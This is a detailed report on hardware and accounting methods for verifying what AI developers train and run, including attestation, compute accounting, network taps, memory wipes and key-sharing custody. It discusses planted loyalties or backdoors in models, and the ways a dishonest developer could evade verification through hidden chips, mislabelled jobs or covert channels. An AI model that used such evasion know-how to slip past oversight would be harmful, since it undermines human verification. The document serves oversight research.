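Widely used AI chips already support confidential computing, the commercial name for running work inside trusted execution environments. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed when running language models on Nvidia's older H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 on the same machine with the protection on and off.

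| Work | Chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests (Chrapek and Copik) | H100 | 4–8% |
| Answering requests, adjusted software (Asad and Grunseid) | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| The same, with a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 B200s | About 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Answering requests, standard software or unfavourable workloads | B200 | 30–40% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |

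The protection slows the system mostly by encrypting communication, and it hardly slows the arithmetic. Each time the processor gives the AI chip a task, the encrypted channel adds at least 12 microseconds. In a simulation of a model generating text, each step involved about 181 such tasks and took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. Asad and Grunseid reduced this to 1.04 times by bundling the tasks together. Bundling doesn't remove the delay from encrypting traffic between AI chips, which accounts for the training overhead.

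If the training figure held for a run with a $100 million computing budget, it would add $10–13 million. That extrapolation is uncertain because a frontier run uses thousands of chips and the tests covered a single server. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only speed. They did not test whether the protection can withstand an attack or how long attestation takes.

Some consumer services already use attestation. Gloria Z describes designs in production at Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, whose main purpose is to show users that the company can't read their conversations. The user's app checks the chip's statement before it sends anything, then encrypts the conversation so that only the sealed area can read it. This check is useful only if outsiders can find out what the measured software does, so the companies publish logs of their releases or provide ways to inspect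 the code. A regulator could make the same check without reading anybody's conversations.

Cohere, which develops its own models, offers businesses an encrypted service with a certificate for each response. Cohere's *Verifying Deployment* warns customers not to treat the details shown in its app as proof, because nothing ties them to the customer's connection. The customer's own software has to check the attestation. To address the swapped-model allegation, the certificate would also have to cover the model's weights.

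The largest providers have done less. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of 22 May 2026. None of the four offered attested answers through its API. Google and Amazon sell sealed computing as infrastructure but had not connected it to their model services. Anthropic has published a design paper on confidential inference. It also signs the reasoning Claude produces before an answer so that its servers can recognise that reasoning later, but the signature doesn't identify the weights or cover the whole answer.

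Ansari rates attestation of the environment in which a model runs as possible within two to three years, and attributes its absence to providers' product decisions rather than missing technology. Ansari rates a certificate for each answer more pessimistically, at a level that corresponds to roughly five to ten years. That seems too long for a basic version, since Duddu and He have already built one for small models and the B200 tests show that protected serving works across eight chips. The estimate may be realistic for a version that can withstand a determined, well-funded developer.

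### Attested training

Hardware can also sign records of training. In July 2024, the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security presented a prototype called AICert. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how it uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component on most servers' main circuit boards.

When the server starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware and system files. AICert then records the training code, settings and data, fine-tunes the model, and adds a hash of the resulting weights. The TPM signs the whole record, called an AI bill of materials. A verifier who has the data can hash it and check that the hash matches the record.

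The training platform described in the section on logs signs similar records, but in AICert the signature is rooted in the TPM, so the verifier depends less on the operator's honesty. Some dependence remains because the prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used a virtual TPM, a software version that Microsoft supplies.

AICert could fine-tune a model but not train one from scratch, and it worked only with data publicly available online. Nobody outside the project had audited it or tested its robustness. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the project had yet to address poisoned data, so someone would still have to read the declared files. Their earlier suggestion that a verifier could use the record to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors is therefore too strong.

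Testing the planted-loyalty allegation would also require an unbroken chain of records from the initial weights to the model now in service. A verifier could check the chain's hashes in minutes, without replaying any training.

Signing a record of a frontier training run is much harder than signing one for a single server. The developer divides the data among thousands of chips, and with some ways of dividing the work, only a few chips handle the training text. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem for checking datasets. Chips also fail regularly in large clusters, so the set of chips signing the record changes during the run.

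The chips constantly combine their updates to the weights, so one machine outside the attested group could contribute updates calculated from undeclared conversations, even if every other machine used the declared data. To prevent this, each machine would have to accept updates only over encrypted links from machines that had passed attestation. The B200 can already encrypt the links within a server.

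### Why a verifier would believe the chip

The case for relying on attestation can be set out in five premises.

1. Only genuine chips hold keys that the manufacturer has certified.
2. Nobody can get a key out of a chip or use it to sign a false statement.
3. The chip measures software correctly and keeps the operator out of the sealed area.
4. The measurement covers everything that affects the result, including changes after startup.
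5. Someone competent has read the source code and found that it does what the developer claims.

If all five hold, the verifier can rely on the signed record without trusting the developer. Careful engineering and review can establish the last two, but the first three depend on the hardware, and much of the work on AI services assumes them. Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works, Duddu and He trust the manufacturers and exclude some kinds of attack, and Tinfoil writes that extracting keys from the processor "is assumed impossible".

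Intel, AMD and Nvidia create or certify the keys in their own chips. Someone with access to that process could produce a valid attestation for any software without having a chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the scheme to accept.

Trusting the chip manufacturer may be tolerable for a dispute inside a company. The chief executive would have to persuade the manufacturer, another large company, to commit fraud, which is much harder than giving orders to an administrator. This trust is less justified if the developer designs its own AI chips, as Google does, because the company would partly be vouching for itself. Governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty have more reason to worry, since the leading manufacturers are American companies.

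Adding a second manufacturer's signature helps less than one might expect, because a forger who had only the processor's key could still lie about which model was running. The AI chip's report covers its identity and firmware, while the processor's measurement covers the serving software and the commitment to the weights.

A verifier can read source code but can't confirm by looking at a finished chip that it has no backdoor. Manufacturers also keep most of their designs and production processes private. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security components of chips, and some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. Experts can check a published design for mistakes and hidden features, but they still need a way to confirm that the factory built that design.

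**Physical possession.** Engineers designed these protections mainly against hostile software and remote administrators, but an AI company accused of misconduct may own the building and have months alone with the machines. Researchers with physical access to servers have broken the protections on both Intel and AMD processors and obtained secret keys, which an attacker can use to sign false statements. When researchers published such attacks in 2025, Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks.

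That is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents machines from a reputable cloud company, but not for a verifier who suspects the owner of the machines. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms against twelve combinations of attacker and ability. Attested inference was adequate in two, partly adequate in six, inadequate in one and not applicable in three. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a company that runs models and has the resources of a state.

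Locked cages, cameras and surprise inspections would make physical attacks riskier. Having the developer rent its machines from an independent cloud company would also help, because the executive would then need accomplices there. Software attacks are easier to deal with, since manufacturers can often fix the flaw with an update. The verifier then has to reject statements from chips that still run the old firmware.

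The weakness matters less for evidence against the developer. If a customer has a signed record showing that the wrong model answered, the developer is unlikely to have forged it, and an employee would need a stolen key to do so. But a dishonest executive would want to forge a record that clears the developer, so the value of such a record depends on how well the hardware resists tampering by its owners.

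### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that could resist tampering by its owner. They would put each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and, if the owner or regulator had chosen this option, permanently disable the AI chip.

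The enclosure addresses the problem of physical possession. Because hardware is difficult to inspect, Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, with a production process that every party can monitor. The parties would still have to trust whoever makes the devices and their keys, but rival governments or companies could oversee production together.

Guarantee processors in many enclosures could combine their records into a single claim, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount. They might even show that no model above a computing limit had ever been trained on a particular set of devices. That would help a developer answer an allegation of a secret training run on those devices, but not on chips outside the set.

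The processors could also enforce rules, such as by encrypting a model's weights before they leave the enclosure so that only approved devices with the required safeguards could run the model. An executive could then no longer get around attestation by having the weights copied to an unlogged machine. The owner alone or a group of governments could set the rules. A device might stop working if it missed a required update, with updates due perhaps every three months.

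Whoever sets the rules could abuse such control to shut down a rival's chips, and many governments would refuse to give a foreign power that ability. A version that only signs records would avoid most of this problem and be enough to check an employee's allegation.

Progress on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) has been slow. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an analysis of hardware proposals, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype the same month. It also reports that the devices were not ready for use and that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written. Supporters have called for a publicly funded research programme, for example in IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

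Commercial chips now have one of the features the proposal needs. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several of them. The 2026 tests on eight B200s show that it now does, within one server. Customers wanted this to protect their models and data, and they might pay for further steps for the same reason. They are less likely to pay for an enclosure that keeps secrets from them.

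The extra circuitry need not take up much space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of hardware mechanisms, describes a related design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. However, nobody has published figures for how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip's communication.

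Time is a bigger obstacle. The April survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in meters that count a chip's operations, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. It classes flexHEG records, like these meters, as technology that still needs research. If flexHEG followed a similar schedule and the companies began in January 2027, the chips would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

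## Accounting for all of a developer's computing

A signed record from a chip describes work on that chip, and a replayed segment describes one stretch of training. Neither shows that the developer did nothing else. To refute the secret-run allegation, the developer has to show that none of its machines worked on a large undeclared model at any time in the period.

Compute accounting compares everything the developer's chips could have computed with what its declared jobs used. Petrie and colleagues describe a developer that wants to prove it has trained no model above some limit. The developer provides verified records of every job in its data centres, shows that none of them contributed to training such a model, and shows that they add up to the data centres' total capacity. If the jobs account for almost all of that capacity, too little was left for an undeclared run above the limit.

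Accounting works better for computing than it would for data or algorithms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that people can easily copy data and algorithms, but large-scale development needs big clusters of physical machines that outsiders can find, count and restrict.

### Four premises

The argument depends on four things:

1. The verifier knows about every chip the developer used.
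2. The verifier knows how much work those chips could do.
3. Every declared job took place as described.
4. The declared jobs use up nearly all the capacity.

The most obvious problem is that a developer could hide chips, either by renting machines through another company or by keeping some at an undisclosed site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking AI chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. In the low-tech version of this tracking, inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors may have to monitor sites as small as about 5,000 chips, since several such sites could train one model together.

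Capacity is also hard to establish, because real jobs reach only part of a chip's published peak speed, and the developer knows best how large that part is. It could claim that a job took 100 hours when efficient code finished it in 90, then use the other ten hours for something else. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much work a site did. They note that calculating the best efficiency a given job could reach on a given cluster, and how much power it should draw, is still an open problem.

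A developer could falsely declare a secret training run as chatbot traffic, and the declared jobs would still add up to its total computing. The verifier therefore has to check what at least some of the jobs contained, as well as their size.

Finally, no cluster is busy all the time, because chips fail, wait for data and stand idle between jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a hypothetical disclosure in which 7% of a company's computing is idle. A dishonest developer could run a hidden job during time it reports as idle. To rule this out, a developer could switch idle chips off under a power meter or fill the time with work that a verifier can check.

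### What fits in a one-percent gap

Consider a cluster of 16,384 chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, or about 40% of an H100's peak. In 90 days it performs

$$16{,}384 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 5.1 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. If verified jobs account for 99% of this, the remaining 1% is $5.1 \times 10^{23}$. A run at the EU's registration threshold of $10^{25}$ would need about 20 times as much, so it could not have taken place on this cluster.

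The planted-loyalty allegation involves far less computing. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes $6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^7 = 2.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about one twenty-thousandth of the gap, and 64 of the chips could do it in 16 minutes. No realistic accounting would detect that, so the verifier has to follow the history of the model's weights instead.

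The gap becomes a problem even for large runs as developers buy more chips. A million chips of this kind could perform $3.1 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 90 days. One percent of that is $3.1 \times 10^{25}$, enough for three runs at the EU threshold. To rule out even one such run, the verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the computing.

How the unaccounted-for computing time is distributed also matters. A large training run needs many chips at the same time, so a few spare minutes scattered across a million chips are less useful than the same total chip time on one idle cluster. A verifier should therefore ask for records by chip and hour, not just a quarterly total.

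### Taps on the cables

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) argues that a verifier who knows only how much computing went into a model, or how a company divided its chips between training and inference, could still miss covert work. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore wants devices outside the developer's servers to collect evidence that identifies every individual job. The design is for rival states that distrust each other's hardware.

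1. Guards, sensors and enclosures isolate a group of servers, such as a pod of a few hundred AI chips, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables.
2. A splitter in each optical cable sends a copy of the light to a network tap. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches without interpreting it.
3. The verifier and the developer both receive the hashes. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
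4. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a manifest that explains it, for example by stating that a certain range of hashes is the answer to a certain request.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching traffic, along with the settings needed to repeat the work, into an isolated set of computers inside its own building.
6. The developer, the verifier and a third party have each supplied one small cluster there. The three clusters repeat the work and compare results, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

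The outside verifier sees only hashes and verdicts. If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the cause might be cheating, a wrongly recorded setting or a hardware fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases.

Taps could also help investigate the allegation of internal misuse. An engineer working for the executive might turn off logging on a server, but the session would still send traffic through the tapped cable, and the developer would have to explain that traffic in the manifest. If an employee knew which pod the executive used and on which afternoon, the verifier could ask for all the traffic from that afternoon.

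But a tap can't cover a site the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar device that would hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving a data centre. Its April version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), puts undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope".

The developer might also get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep such leaks below about a kilobit per second, but not eliminate them. At that rate, smuggling out a 400-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take a century. But a 1,000-token answer would take about half a minute, so the limit is much better at preventing secret training than at preventing an executive from getting secret advice.

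### Replaying a model's answers

The verifier checks whether traffic that looks like a chatbot's answers is genuine by rerunning the declared model on the recorded questions. Rounding differences seem to cause less trouble here than in replayed training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), on which Cankaya's design relies, reports exact replay with two widely used, unmodified programs for running models.

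For an exact replay, the verifier needs to know how many requests the chips processed together at each step, as well as the details of the chips and software. The number of requests changes while the service is running, but the developer can log it as a single number. If the verifier uses different chips, software can imitate the original chips' rounding. Cankaya has shown this for a 4-billion-parameter model, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

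Exactness matters because if honest answers can vary slightly, a developer could hide the results of a secret job in the variation. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* tolerates some mismatch but measures how much information it could hide. The verifier reruns an approved model and checks how well it predicts each token that left the servers. By a standard formula, a token with predicted probability $p$ has room for $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of unexplained information, which is one bit if the model gives the token a 50% chance and about 0.015 bits at 99%.

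If the verifier replays 3,000 random records and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false. Cankaya points out that this number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. But on the 16,384-chip cluster, 0.1% of the computing is $5.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations, enough for about 2,100 of the fine-tuning jobs described above. If the developer hid only one such job, the verifier would need about 6.4 million checks to have a 95% chance of catching it, assuming that each record covers the same amount of computing.

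The design is still a working draft, and nobody has built the full system. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Several parts still need development, such as a hardwired device to remove hidden signals from network traffic. Tapping the much faster links between AI chips is even harder. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya leaves open whether splitting the light in these links would weaken the signal too much, and recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone.

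### Data centres that can only run inference

Another approach is to make large-scale training impractical in a data centre, so that the verifier has less to check. Machines that train a model together must exchange updates for all its parameters, whereas answering questions requires only text to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits especially promising for this reason. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else.

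Suppose the slow link carries 10 MB per second. At four bytes per token, it could carry 2.5 million tokens per second, which is plenty for a text chatbot. Sending an update for a 400-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 11 hours, which is too slow for ordinary training, where updates are exchanged every few seconds.

Newer training methods weaken this defence by letting each group of chips work alone for longer and then send a compressed update. Compression by a factor of 100 would cut the 11 hours to about seven minutes. Ansari warns that the computing and bandwidth on each machine can look just like non-AI work under these methods. Nobody seems to know how well these methods work across the thousands of groups that a frontier run would need. A service that produces video would also need a higher limit, which would leave more room for hidden updates.

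Memory wipes could make these methods harder to use. A training run carries its state from one step to the next, and for a 400-billion-parameter model that state is about 4.8 TB. If the developer regularly has to erase everything in a group of machines and reload only approved weights, the run loses its progress unless the developer first sends the state out. Sending it out at 10 MB per second would take more than five days.

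To check that the memory is empty without relying on the developer's word, the verifier has the developer fill it with data that the verifier can predict, leaving no space for anything else. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a test of this method by the engineering company Amodo Design. The verifier sends a short seed, and the machine expands it into a huge set of hashes, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows one millisecond for each reply. The processor in the test could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the engineers arranged the data to make recomputing a missing value take at least 65,536.

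Scaling up from its tests, Amodo estimated that wiping the working memory of one compute tray in Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 TB of disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down during long writes. One drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged about 160. Keeping disks out of the monitored machines would avoid this delay, and Amodo plans to study how a data centre could work that way. It still has to deal with network switches, which have their own memory.

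In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues look for a property that separates inference from training whatever code the developer runs. They argue that inference naturally breaks up into small, independent pieces, and that frontier training cannot. Given the fixed weights and code, a verifier can reproduce an answer from its prompt, and even a million-token prompt is only about 4 MB. To reproduce the result of a training run, the verifier would need all the training text, about 60 TB for 15 trillion tokens. Dividing the run into single steps doesn't help much, because each step needs the 4.8 TB of state from the one before.

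A developer could therefore prove that all its work came in small pieces without revealing what the pieces were. Reuter and colleagues argue that such a proof would rule out a frontier training run, even if the developer designed a new algorithm to evade the test. The proof probably wouldn't rule out planting a loyalty in a model, since a developer can do that by fine-tuning a small add-on whose state is thousands of times smaller than the full model's.

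Allowing inference while forbidding training also has a more general problem. In reinforcement learning, models spend much of the time generating answers, which is inference. A developer could generate those answers in a monitored data centre and do the remaining training on a small hidden cluster. Ansari thinks the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

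The AI Futures Project combines most of these methods in a proposal called Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. For verification, engineers would convert existing data centres to inference only. They would remove the fast network between racks, limit the bandwidth of the slower one, wipe memory, and replay samples of the recorded traffic. Aspects of this conversion were in progress in July 2026, according to the project's *Plan A* follow-up on further research.

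Hidden chips remain the main weakness. The project estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the US unambiguous evidence. A reader who quotes this estimate in a comment on the follow-up puts the median at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. At the speed used above, that many chips could perform $4.7 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 90 days, over 400 times the EU threshold. A single company would find it much harder to hide that many chips.

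### How ready the methods are

Researchers have mostly studied these methods as ways to check compliance with treaties. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that cover uses of thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon states could use particular methods.

| Method | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips on site | Possible immediately, with access (Scher and Thiergart) |
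| Bandwidth limits | Probably need only minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Identifying training from power use | Probably difficult against a state that tries to hide it (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Rerunning some declared jobs | Needs computers that both sides trust, "a tall order" (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Security features built into chips | Could reveal the most, but pose unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges (Baker and colleagues) |
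| Network taps | Can go on existing hardware, but the strongest versions need redesigned parts near the chips (Baker and colleagues) |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can go on existing hardware, but analysis is unsolved and probably needs separate trusted clusters (Baker and colleagues) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use; results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal (Baker and colleagues) |
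| Interviews with staff | Fairly simple; results depend on how well accomplices lie (Baker and colleagues) |
| National intelligence | Has precedents, but other parties can't easily check the findings (Baker and colleagues) |

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given strong political will and physical access. Most of the technical methods they cover would need years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about all six layers but expect that developers could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable approaches, but he expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

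A domestic regulator checking a company has a much easier job, because the hardest requirements in these designs come from assuming that the suspect is a state with its own chip factories, intelligence services and control over the local police. A company buys its chips from a few suppliers and rents others from cloud providers, and a regulator with the right legal powers can demand sales records and invoices from all of them. The regulator can also enter the company's buildings, seize machines and question staff under oath.

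The regulator could also supply the replay computers, because a company under its jurisdiction can't insist on a third cluster from a neutral country. Ordinary commercial hardware might be good enough, since an AI company is unlikely to have compromised Nvidia's products.

Some problems are worse for a domestic regulator, though. A company can move a job to a foreign data centre beyond the regulator's reach. The regulator may have far less money and expertise than an intelligence agency. If the government is a customer for the secret work, its own regulator may not want to find it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can itself concentrate information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the hardware.

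### Anthropic's delayed training run

A current claim shows how much of this is available today. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research continues. Like a denial of the secret-run allegation, this is a claim that a certain kind of computation isn't happening.

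Outsiders can currently check very little of a developer's claim to have delayed a frontier pre-training run. A later release date would be consistent with a delay, but ordinary engineering trouble could also explain it. Power use at the data centres would provide almost no evidence, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. The European Commission may receive a confidential notification before the main run, but that doesn't prove that training hadn't already begun. The best evidence would come from staff, because many engineers would have to know about such a run and any of them could contradict the company.

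An auditor could do a basic version of compute accounting without new hardware. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, whose invoices show chip-hours independently of Anthropic's own records. The auditor would compare these invoices, and records for any other chips the company uses, with the company's list of jobs. If the totals normally matched to within 1%, an unlisted run that used even a tenth of the chips for six weeks would be easy to see. The comparison wouldn't reveal a run that the company had labelled as something else.

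The "research" label is hard to check, because Anthropic says that research is continuing and a large experiment can look a lot like the start of pre-training. The company could state a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of operations for any training job, including all later jobs that continue from its checkpoints. It would also give an outside party the hash of every large checkpoint. If a "research" checkpoint from December later became the starting point of the new model, the hashes would show it.

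Larsen and Dean propose making such audits routine. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing among customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their illustration, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19%. Disclosures from before and after Anthropic's announcement would show whether it had made a similar shift, although the company could delay one training run and use the same chips for other capabilities research.

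For the new model itself, Anthropic could offer stronger evidence by taking a random number that a public service publishes in January and mixing it into the seed that determines the model's initial weights. A verifier could later replay the first segment of training and a sample of the rest to check that the released model was trained from those weights. Because nobody could have known the number in December, the recorded run can't have started then. This would not rule out a second model, trained in December and used to write training data for the official one. To rule that out, the auditor would still need an account of all the chips for the six weeks.

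## Who keeps the records and who may open them

Outsiders could learn from a complete account of Anthropic's chips for those six weeks, if Anthropic kept one, only after someone with a right to read it did so. At present the developer mostly decides who has that right. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first, although it gave access to similar US organisations, according to a Financial Times story summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Developers grant this kind of access voluntarily. This is a bigger problem when an employee makes an allegation, because those who decide on access may be under suspicion themselves.

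### Four custody arrangements

The records that matter for the internal-misuse allegation are the usage log, the approvals, and the stored prompts and outputs. A company could keep them in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What leadership could still do | What a thief or hostile government could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps everything | Destroy, rewrite, delay or withhold any record | Nothing beyond what a break-in at the company already offers |
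| The company keeps the records and sends hashes to outside witnesses | Destroy, delay or withhold records, but not alter them unnoticed | From the witnesses, only the log's size and timing |
| A custodian also holds encrypted copies, and the company holds the key | Refuse to hand over the key or "lose" it; stop sending copies | From the custodian, files it can't read |
| The same, but several outside parties share the key | Send false copies, or stop sending them | Everything, if it compromises enough of the key holders |

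Hashes held by outsiders can't restore a log that the company has destroyed, and an executive who expects the log to ruin him might prefer the penalty for losing it.

A custodian removes that option. The custodian could be an audit firm or a court registry, and it would have little to store, since the log in the earlier example grows by only 2 GB a day. It doesn't need the model's weights, which are the most valuable thing to steal, so they stay where they are.

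If the company alone holds the key, though, it can still keep everyone out. Giving the key to the custodian would solve this but make the custodian a tempting target, because the prompts an AI company's staff write contain much of its research. A bribed clerk, or a government with power over the custodian, could then read all of it. Splitting the key among several parties avoids both problems.

A custodian can't tell whether an encrypted file contains the real log or random noise. The company could send noise for years, and nobody would notice until a dispute. To prevent this, the key holders should regularly open the copy for a randomly chosen day and check that its hash matches the one the witnesses hold. The custodian should also report any missing delivery the same day.

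### Splitting the key

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 5, and uses the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 5x.$$

The holders receive $f(1) = 12$, $f(2) = 17$ and $f(3) = 22$. Any two of these points determine the line, and the key is the line's value at $x = 0$. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can have any value at $x = 0$. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders instead of two, the scheme uses a parabola.

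Requiring every holder to take part is risky. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election in 2025 because one of three trustees had lost his part of the decryption key and the system needed all three. The association then moved to a two-of-three system, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). The trustee lost his part by accident, but in a dispute about an AI company, an executive with influence over one holder could arrange a deliberate loss and make it look like an accident.

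For illustration, assume that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, all independently.

| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can open the records | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring three of five shares to open the records looks like a sensible choice. The company could hold one share, since it could neither open the records alone nor block the others. The regulator, a court, an audit firm and an institution abroad might hold the other four. But assuming that the holders are independent is optimistic, because a government that controlled both the regulator and the court would need only one more share.

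### A check agreed in advance

Even with good custody, lawyers could argue for months about what a verifier may see. A developer and a regulator could settle most of this before any dispute by agreeing on a rapid check with five parts:

- A narrow question, with blanks for the details. For example: "On [date], did [person], or anyone acting for them, use a model with its safeguards off for a purpose that no approval then in force covered?"
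- A named record, here the log, approvals and usage policy that match the hash the witnesses hold for that date.
- A deadline, say 24 hours.
- A sealed place of examination, consisting of a machine with hardware attestation and a locked room for anything that a person has to read.
- An answer of "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

The company would approve the wording of the question but not see the name and date the regulator fills in, because it could probably guess from them who had complained.

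Suppose an employee reports that the three Tuesday sessions from the section on logs were about election strategy and took place in July, after the model's only waiver had expired. The check might go as follows.

| Hours | What happens | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The regulator's duty officer interviews the employee, fills in the question and tells the custodian to preserve the copies | Assumption |
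| 2–6 | The officer tells the company that a check has begun. The company may object, and an arbitrator who can see the completed question decides | Assumption |
| 2–10 | Three key holders check the sealed machine's attestation and release their shares | Assumption, allowing for different time zones |
| 10–11 | The machine decrypts the log, compares it with the witnesses' hash and searches it | Calculation: 2 GB should take minutes, and the rest is margin |
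| 11–15 | Two examiners read the three sessions in the locked room | Assumption |
| 15–21 | A lawyer chosen in advance by the company's independent directors reads the same sessions and may point to an approval or another explanation | Assumption |
| 21–24 | The examiners agree on an answer and sign it | Assumption |

The machine can quickly confirm that the sessions took place, that the safeguards were off and that the waiver had expired. Deciding whether the purpose was forbidden takes human judgment, and this step is the most likely to cause delays. A rule against "political use" would lead to an argument about whether lobbying counts, so the company has to write its rules precisely if it wants quick answers. A "yes" also wouldn't show whether the executive personally ran the sessions, and a "no" would cover only machines that can't run without logging.

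Executives with something to hide would prefer that examiners answer "cannot tell" rather than "yes", so the examiners should also report whether the company handed over everything it was required to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. It also recommends that independent mediators resolve access disputes quickly to avoid delaying the audit.

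### Trials of sealed examination

Nobody seems to have tried a check like this on a real allegation, but several organisations have tested the sealed machine it relies on. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret test.

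Each side first supplied a fake version of its material in the same format as the real one. A researcher wrote the test code using the fakes, both sides reviewed and approved it, and the sealed machine then ran it on the real material. With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The machine produced certificates showing that it had run only the approved code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). However, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the evaluators could see the model's architecture, so the process would not have kept it secret.

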